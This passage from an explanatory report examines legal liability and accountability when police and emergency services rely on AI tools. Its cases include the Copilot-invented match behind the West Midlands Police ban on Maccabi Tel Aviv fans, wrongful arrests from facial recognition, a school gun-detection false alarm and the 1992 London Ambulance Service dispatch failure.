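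Signing a report makes the officer answerable for every sentence, but it doesn't show how carefully they read it. The software's first draft can help show this. If the report says a man "lunged" but the video shows him stumbling, a defence lawyer can use the draft to find out whether the officer wrote that word or kept it from the software. An agency could also look for officers who sign hundreds of drafts unchanged.

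### Who pays for an unlawful arrest in England

Someone unlawfully arrested by a constable in England or Wales can sue the chief constable. Constables are not employees, so Parliament created this liability by statute, and it is now in section 88 of the Police Act 1996. Damages come from the police fund. The claimant can also sue the constable, but usually has little reason to.

The chief constable has to pay even if the force trained the constable well and chose good software. The claimant only needs to show that the constable acted unlawfully, for instance by making an arrest without personally holding the reasonable suspicion that *O'Hara* requires. This makes compensation easier to get, but a court may never need to ask why the force chose a particular threshold.

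If an officer reasonably believes a false alert and lawfully arrests the wrong man, the man's claim for false imprisonment fails against the chief constable too, as Hough's did. Today he might still have a claim under data protection, equality or human rights law, but he would have to identify something the force itself did wrong.

### Suing officers and cities in America

In the United States, people can sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was already "clearly established". To decide whether it was, courts often look for an earlier case with similar facts. Few cases have involved facial recognition, so an officer can argue that no court had yet ruled that such a use was unlawful. A judge may accept that argument without deciding whether the use was lawful, so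 the next person who sues can face the same defense.

A judge's approval does not automatically protect the officer who asked for a warrant. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a Rhode Island state trooper obtained warrants to arrest a couple after he heard about a wiretapped phone call that mentioned marijuana at a party. A grand jury declined to indict them, and they sued him. The Supreme Court rejected the trooper's argument that submitting his evidence to a judge protected him from liability. It held that an officer can be liable if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the evidence did not establish probable cause and that he should not have applied for the warrant.

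Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), an officer who requests a warrant remains responsible for the request even if a judge approves it. A detective who requests a warrant on a facial recognition match alone therefore cannot rely entirely on the judge to catch a mistake. However, a judge's approval often helps officers in court, and in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012) the Supreme Court treated it as strong evidence that the officers had acted reasonably.

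State corroboration laws give victims limited help. An officer who breaks a state statute does not, by that fact alone, lose immunity from a federal constitutional claim, although the violation may help persuade a court that the officer behaved unreasonably.

Cities have no qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for their officers' mistakes. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count if the city was "deliberately indifferent" to people's rights. Courts usually want evidence of similar earlier violations, so the first person harmed by a new tool has a harder case than people harmed later.

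The American approach can direct attention to the agency's choices, as people who blame agencies and suppliers want. An American lawyer has a reason to investigate the force's training and facial recognition policy, which an English lawyer may not need to do. But the victim may get nothing if the officer has immunity and the city's policy looked adequate on paper.

Officers rarely pay victims with their own money. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98% of the money that victims recovered in the civil rights cases she studied. Personal liability may still worry officers, because they cannot be certain that their employer will pay.

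### When the supplier has to pay

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 and expressly included software. Lawyers had disagreed about whether software on its own was a "product" under the 1985 directive. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, which apply to products placed on the market after that date.

Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. They must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Secret code makes this hard to prove, so the directive gives claimants three kinds of help:

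- A court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible.
- The court presumes a defect if the supplier refuses to disclose the evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

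A supplier also cannot use somebody else's contributing mistake to reduce what it owes the victim. If a defective ranking and a careless call handler both contributed to a death, the supplier can still owe the family the full amount. This removes much of the financial benefit of a moral crumple zone, although the supplier could argue that the call handler's decision was the real cause, or try to recover part of the money from the force later.

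The directive does not make police forces liable merely for using defective software. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over AI harm caused by someone's fault, including that of the AI system's user. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume some causal links. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

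That loss has a limited effect here because the Commission had not meant the proposal to cover harm from a human decision in which AI only provided information or advice. It reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act in the ordinary way. Most tools that police officers and call handlers use are advisory, so the proposal would have left out many of the cases in which it is hardest to separate the person's mistake from the tool's.

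Britain still relies on its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the older EU directive. It is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. American law varies by state, and courts have disagreed about when software is a product. In both countries, an injured person can try to prove that the supplier was negligent, but the supplier usually controls the necessary evidence.

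### The invented call in Munich, Manchester and New York

Suppose the call handler who accepted the low ranking worked for the police in Munich. Under Article 11, a court would ask whether he made a decision or only passed on the software's. He heard the caller and could have raised her priority, which would support the force's argument that he made the decision himself. If call handlers accepted almost every ranking, the caller's family could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the ranking was itself the decision.

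Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, it will not be enough that the operator clicked to accept the software's output. The police force will need to show that he understood the software's limits and had the time and authority to act on his doubt. He did not know that the software struggled with quiet speech, and he had to justify overriding it but not accepting its output. The supplier will probably have breached its duties too if it knew about the fault and did not tell the force.

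Under German law, the state normally pays when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to a victim, so the family could sue the state but normally not the call handler. They could also sue the supplier. The new product liability rules would apply if the supplier had put the software on the market after 9 December 2026, and the engineers' test results would be valuable evidence of a defect. The family would still have to show that a higher ranking would probably have saved her, and the forty minutes between the call and the attack would help them do so.

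In Manchester, the call handler's doubt might count in the force's favour. It shows that he listened and considered whether the ranking was right, so a court could find his involvement meaningful even though he gave in. That would satisfy the British test, although the test would not have protected the caller.

Her family would have trouble suing for negligence because of *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). Joanna Michael rang 999 in 2009 and said her former boyfriend had hit her and was coming back to kill her. The call reached a neighbouring force, which graded it as needing an immediate response. Its call handler did not mention the threat to kill when she passed the call on to South Wales Police, who gave it a lower grade. Michael's former boyfriend murdered her before officers arrived. The Supreme Court held, by five to two, that the police had owed Michael no duty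 of care in negligence, but it let her family pursue a claim based on her right to life.

The invented caller's family could make the same human rights claim against the chief constable. They would have to show that the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to her life and did not take reasonable steps. Last year's assault was in the force's own records, so the software's failure to find it would not necessarily excuse the force.

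The negligence claim would be stronger if the call handler had promised that officers were coming and the caller had stayed in the flat as a result. An ambulance service can also owe a duty once it accepts a call. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack, although the control room had assured her doctor that it was on its way. A family could therefore find it easier to sue over the same kind of ranking error if the caller had needed a paramedic instead of a police officer.

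None of the American rules on facial recognition and police reports would apply to the call in New York. The family would probably lose a constitutional claim, because the Supreme Court has held that the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court rejected a claim by a mother whose estranged husband killed their three daughters after the police failed to enforce a restraining order.

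State law offers a better chance if somebody promised help. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman in a suburb of Buffalo called 911 about a burglar, and the person who answered told her help would come "right away". He took down the wrong address, and the burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld damages against the county and the city because she had relied on the promise when she might have left the house. In the invented case, the family would need to know exactly what the call handler said. They could also try suing the supplier under state law.

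### A human in name only

Ben Green's objection that human oversight can legitimise bad tools applies to some of these rules. Two people can complete a biometric check by looking at the same pair of photographs. A California officer can sign a report without comparing it with the video. A call handler could meet the British test by thinking about a bad ranking and then accepting it because he is busy.

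Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human review can help exempt a tool from the high-risk duties. For example, a tool that summarises medical reports for someone deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, partly because that person must review the relevant information in the reports. But people use summaries to avoid reading the full reports. If the official has no time to read them, the supplier is exempt partly because of a check that does not happen.

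Defenders can reply that the main rules expect much more than a person's presence. The AI Act requires the people overseeing systems to have competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also makes the point that oversight depends on someone who can recognise when a system may be wrong. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court considered more than who formally made the decision, and the judges in *Bridges* held that a human check did not excuse the force from looking for bias. The draft guidelines treat call ranking as high-risk even when the call handler makes the final decision.

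That reply is right about what the strongest rules demand, but the rules have little effect unless someone checks whether agencies follow them. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO's 2026 audits found that forces needed clearer senior oversight of facial recognition and better training for the staff who use it. These are basic conditions for competent review, and forces were using the technology without fully meeting them.

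*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The invented control room could pass a checklist because its call handlers had training, a named supervisor and an override function. For an experiment, an inspector could simulate a shift with six callers always waiting, include 50 recorded calls with wrong rankings, and count how many rankings the staff corrected. If they corrected only five, the force would have to give them more time, make overriding easier or stop relying on them to catch errors.

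## Who was held to account after recorded failures

Who is held accountable for a harmful decision depends partly on who asks questions afterwards and how persistently. The closest questioning in Britain so far has been about a football match that never took place.

### The match Copilot invented

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. These groups bring together councils, police forces and others to advise on safety at sports grounds. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that the council made the decision on the group's advice, and that the group had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police.

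Six weeks earlier, the force's intelligence manager had asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, when Maccabi last played in the UK. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United that never happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described how the error spread in a letter that UK Parliament published. On the day of the search, the manager emailed the result to the silver commander, the officer who plans how to police an event. The silver commander noted it in his plan, and the manager repeated it to senior officers on 17 September. The false match still appeared in a written report for the advisory group on 23 October, 48 days after the search.

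The report gave the date of the match as 9 November 2023. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition, and a check of West Ham's results would have shown this.

The intelligence manager could have checked the information before sending the email, and the silver commander before using it. The senior officers could have asked where it came from. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the force had also bypassed its own safeguards. He wrote that some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure. The commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the force's report, although someone at the most senior level of the force approved it.

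The advisory group was the last check on the police recommendation. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, although its chair had asked the force for robust information. The group was poorly placed to test the police's intelligence because it relied on them for it, and the committee acknowledged that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess the force.

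### Two wrong answers to Parliament

On 1 December 2025, the MPs asked Guildford about the match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from AI. On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Another member of the force told inspectors that it came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he learned this on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later.

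The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had had five weeks since the first hearing to find out. The committee accused him of a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Guildford's ignorance is a better excuse for his conduct in September than in January, because a chief constable can't check every email from an intelligence manager. By January, MPs had asked him specifically about the source of a false statement, so he had both a reason and the authority to find out.

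### How much the AI search mattered

The invented match was not a simple cause of the original ban. The advisory group made its decision on 16 October, a week before the force finished its written report, and Cooke found that the force's spoken briefings before the decision were largely accurate. On 24 October the group used the report in what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration" of the ban, and left the ban in place.

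The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. In another, the force claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river when their team played in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Dutch police told inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The force also claimed that 5,000 officers had been deployed, a figure that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch police put the number at 1,200.

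AI may have contributed more than the invented match. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. The gold commander, who set the strategy for the operation, included some of this questionable information in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, before the ban. The MPs do not say exactly which claims came from Copilot, so it is hard to judge how far the tool influenced the recommendation.

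Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The force had come to see Maccabi's fans as unusually dangerous, and it overstated their part in the disorder. This resembles the selective adherence that researchers found in Dutch police officers, who were more inclined to follow software when its output matched their own views. A claim about fans throwing people into a river fitted what the force expected to hear. The West Ham match was not evidence of how the fans behaved, and officers may have accepted it just because it looked like a harmless detail.

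Better software would therefore have removed some errors but might not have changed the recommendation. The force had grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people had called on others to arm themselves before the match. But it presented the visiting fans as the main source of danger, and no one in the force effectively challenged that account.

### Who paid for the error

Guildford, who had led the force for just over three years, retired in January 2026 after the Home Secretary publicly withdrew her confidence in him. PC Gamer's *UK police chief resigns over AI intel embarrassment* reports that he blamed a political and media frenzy.

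His retirement did not end the matter. On 26 August 2026, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating five people. It had found an indication that three of them may have committed gross misconduct, the most serious category, which can justify dismissal:

- Guildford may have failed to scrutinise the report properly.
- A senior officer who played a leading part in compiling it allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. Investigators are also examining how the officer handled sensitive intelligence.
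- A staff member who researched the match allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of briefings.

The other two are senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct. One allegedly lacked diligence in overseeing the operation, and both allegedly lacked balance in what they said about Maccabi supporters. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. A misconduct panel can still put a former officer on a list that bars him from working for the police again.

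In the investigation, the staff member who typed the query faces the same category of allegation as the former head of the force. This is some evidence that blame does not always fall on the lowest-ranking person alone. The allegation also covers the failure to correct the error later, which is fairer than treating one bad search as the whole offence.

Other bodies were slower to accept a share of responsibility. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs in November 2025 that "accountability and liability" for the ban rested with the advisory group. Guildford had also told the Home Secretary that the decision was ultimately the group's, but the group had relied on the police. Each body pointed to another's role, which is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. The MPs criticised both the group and Foster, who they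 thought had put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account.

The affair appears to have led to the loss of the force's leader and much public trust without greatly lowering its official ratings. Lynn Joyce, the force's head of internal audit, took the affair into account in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) and still gave "reasonable assurance" about how the force governs itself and manages risk. However, Joyce gave nine audits, including one on how the force manages information, the lowest or second-lowest rating. HMICFRS's *West Midlands Police makes improvements in the service provided to the public*, published in November 2026, graded the force good in one area of policing and adequate in seven. These reviews cover far more than one football match, so they do not contradict Cooke's findings.

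West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report asks the College of Policing to update its guidance on intelligence and chief constables to introduce robust checks on any intelligence produced with AI. It also recommends that members of advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the results. If a declaration had named Copilot as the source for the match, the silver commander would have had a clear reason to look the match up.

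This case supports holding both operators and agencies accountable. Checking the match would have taken a minute, and nobody was under the kind of pressure that a call handler faces. But the error also passed through several people because the force had no working system for catching it. The argument for holding Microsoft accountable is weaker, since the force used a general-purpose assistant, without authorisation, for work that required verified facts. The case also weakens the simple argument for using AI as decision support, because people made every decision and were free to question what they had read, but none of them did.

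### Angela Lipps's 163 days in jail

Nobody was detained over the invented match, but in the United States a facial recognition result helped put Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, in jail for more than five months.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. After software suggested Lipps as a possible match, a Fargo detective compared photographs of her with bank footage and concluded that her face, build and hair matched the suspect's. US marshals arrested Lipps at her home on 14 July 2025.

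A Tennessee jail held Lipps for 108 days as a fugitive before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the crimes. The police met with her and her lawyer on 19 December, and prosecutors dropped the case on 24 December. By then she had lost her home, car and dog.

The detective's comparison added little as a second check because it relied on the same resemblance as the software. Bank or phone records would have been independent evidence, and a prosecutor or the judge who approved the warrant could have asked for them. The courts in Tennessee were less likely to catch the error, because an extradition hearing mainly establishes whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant. Lipps was that person, though the warrant should not have named her.

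In March 2026, Fargo's police chief acknowledged errors. He said the software belonged to the neighbouring West Fargo police, his department's leaders had not known about it, and he had barred its use. Like West Midlands Police, the department had let a tool influence its work before its leaders had decided whether to allow it.

This is one of the strongest cases for holding an operator accountable, because the detective had months to check and the usual excuse of time pressure does not apply. But the department also needed a rule requiring independent evidence before a warrant, and someone to review the evidence while a woman who said she had never been to North Dakota was in jail. Banning one supplier's software does not create either safeguard, and an officer could still make the same mistake with an anonymous tip or another force's facial search.

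### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Green's main policing example is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. In October 2018, a thief stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's cameras, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The report sent to Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and not probable cause for arrest.

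A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up anyway and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020 outside his house, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The state police had correctly warned the detective about the tool's limits, so neither a supplier nor another agency had hidden them. The line-up then made the lead look like an eyewitness identification, but the contractor was only comparing a photograph with a video, as the software had already done.

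Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the companies behind the software. In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use facial recognition. Besides the limits on arrests and line-ups described earlier, the settlement included three terms that reach beyond his own case:

- The police must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of errors with people of colour.
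- They must audit every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These terms matter more for other people than the money does. The audit might identify someone who was arrested in the same way but never found a lawyer, and a court can act if the city breaks its promises, which makes them harder to ignore than an internal policy. Detroit had tightened its rules after Williams's arrest became public in 2020, yet in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They had again relied on a facial recognition match followed by a photo line-up.

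The case favours holding the agency accountable. The detective made a poor decision, but Woodruff's arrest suggests that removing him alone would not have prevented the next one. One drawback of the settlement is that the judge did not have to rule on whether the detective had violated the Constitution, so the case did not create a clear precedent for the next person to use against a claim of qualified immunity.

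### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside after football practice with an empty packet of Doritos. An Omnilert system that searches school camera video for guns flagged an image of him. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him before they found the packet.

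According to Omnilert, its staff confirmed that the image appeared to show a gun and passed it to the school district's security team. The security team found no weapon in the image and cancelled the alert. The school's principal, who did not know the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police.

One human check failed. At the next, a person saw what the software had missed, as supporters of decision support can fairly point out, but the cancellation did not reach the person who acted. A check can prevent harm only if the cancellation stops the response. The district could have required the security team to speak to the principal directly, or set up the system so that nobody could pass on a cancelled alert without seeing that it was cancelled.

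The police officers had the least opportunity to discover the mistake in advance. They had a report of a gun at a school, which would justify a fast response even if it came from a nervous parent. It may not have justified pointing guns at an unarmed boy, but the department defended the officers' conduct as proportionate to the information they had. The district's superintendent defended the system, saying it was meant to prompt a human review.

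Omnilert expressed regret but said the system had worked as intended. That answer is reasonable only if the company's responsibility ends when it sends an image to its customer. Its reviewers had also seen a gun where there was none, and the company knew that armed officers might respond within minutes. It should at least have to disclose how often its software and its reviewers make that mistake.

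The case mainly supports holding the agency accountable, because the failure was in how the district passed on a correct decision. It also shows the danger of letting a tool trigger a response directly. If the software had called the police itself, the security team's review would have come too late.

### Arrests in Florida and England

In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. Facial recognition software had reported a 93% match, and witnesses then picked him from a photo line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case. A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the suspect is guilty, although an investigator could easily read it that way. The score also does not show how many other people in the database look almost as similar. The line-up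 added less evidence than it seemed to, as in Detroit and in the Orlando case described earlier.

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, had a similar experience in England. In January 2026, officers arrested him in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police had searched for the burglar's face in custody photographs, which included one of Choudhury from an earlier arrest that led to no charge. The force said its investigators had made their own visual assessment after the match.

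If that is true, the investigators are accountable for their assessment, but the software influenced it. By emphasising their judgement, the force answers the charge that officers blindly obeyed a machine, but leaves out its own choice to use an algorithm with known biases. The case therefore supports holding both the investigators and the force accountable. It also partly supports Elish's concern, because the human check that was supposed to protect Choudhury became the official explanation for his arrest.

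### An ambulance service that removed the human decision

No official inquiry is known to have found that an AI recommendation caused serious harm in emergency dispatch. The nearest precedent dates from 1992 and did not involve AI in the modern sense. On 26 October that year, the London Ambulance Service began using a computer system designed to choose and send ambulances with little human involvement. The software lost track of vehicles, sent several ambulances to some calls and left other callers waiting. Those callers then rang again, which added to the queue.

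Staff went back to a partly manual method the next day. The chief executive had already resigned when the system failed completely on 4 November and staff returned to paper.

A public inquiry reported in February 1993 that neither the system nor its users had been ready. Managers had insisted on an unrealistic timetable and chosen an inexpensive bid from a supplier with no experience of similar projects. The inquiry did not hold the control room staff mainly responsible, since they had little power to correct the software's errors.

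This partly supports the people who want to replace human judgement, because they predict that an agency will have to answer for its system when there is no operator to blame. But that is not enough, because investigators could identify the right people only afterwards, too late to help callers who needed an ambulance that night.

Errors by dispatch software can be harder to detect than errors by facial recognition, so the absence of a recent case does not show that dispatch software is safer. A man wrongly arrested for a burglary knows that something has gone wrong, and his lawyer can ask how the police found him. A caller whom software ranks too low may know only that help came late. If she dies, even an inquest could struggle to establish whether an earlier ambulance would have saved her.

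### Cases that stay hidden

The known cases over-represent mistakes that somebody could prove, so they cannot show how often tools cause harm or how often anyone is held to account for it. Lipps had bank records that placed her in another state, and West Ham's fixture list is public. An innocent suspect who was at home alone has no such proof, and may plead guilty to a lesser charge without learning that the police used facial recognition.

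The known cases can make operators look more careless than they usually are. Suppose police wrongly arrest 100 people after false matches, and only the ten with the clearest alibis become known. One phone call would have cleared the suspect in each of those ten cases, so the officers look negligent. In many of the other 90, a careful officer might have found nothing to clear the suspect. The known cases are good evidence that some officers skip easy checks, but they don't reliably show that easy checks would prevent most wrongful arrests.

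They also leave out the times when the system worked. The news rarely covers an officer who compares two photographs and lets a man go within minutes, or an offender whom the police would not have found without the software.

Publicity affects the consequences too. The Home Affairs Committee does not ordinarily examine the operational decisions of individual forces, but it made an exception because the ban on Maccabi fans had attracted so much attention. A false detail in a report on a suspected burglar would probably not have brought a chief constable before Parliament twice, even if it had done more harm to the person concerned.

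With those limits, the table lists the main publicly known consequences. Some of the gaps may be filled later, because investigations and lawsuits can take years.

| Case | Operators | Agency and its leaders | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police, 2025 | One staff member and three senior officers under investigation | Chief constable retired and is under investigation, and the force restricted AI | No penalty reported |
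| Angela Lipps, 2025 | No penalty reported | Chief acknowledged errors and barred the software | No penalty reported |
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Detective sued, but the city paid | $300,000 and reforms that a court can enforce | Not sued |
| Baltimore County, 2025 | Police department defended its officers | Public criticism of the school district | Expressed regret and defended the system |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | No penalty reported | No penalty reported | No penalty reported |
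| Alvi Choudhury, 2026 | Force defended their assessment | Public criticism | No penalty reported |
| London Ambulance Service, 1992 | Not the inquiry's main target | Chief executive resigned, and the inquiry criticised managers | Inquiry criticised its inexperience |
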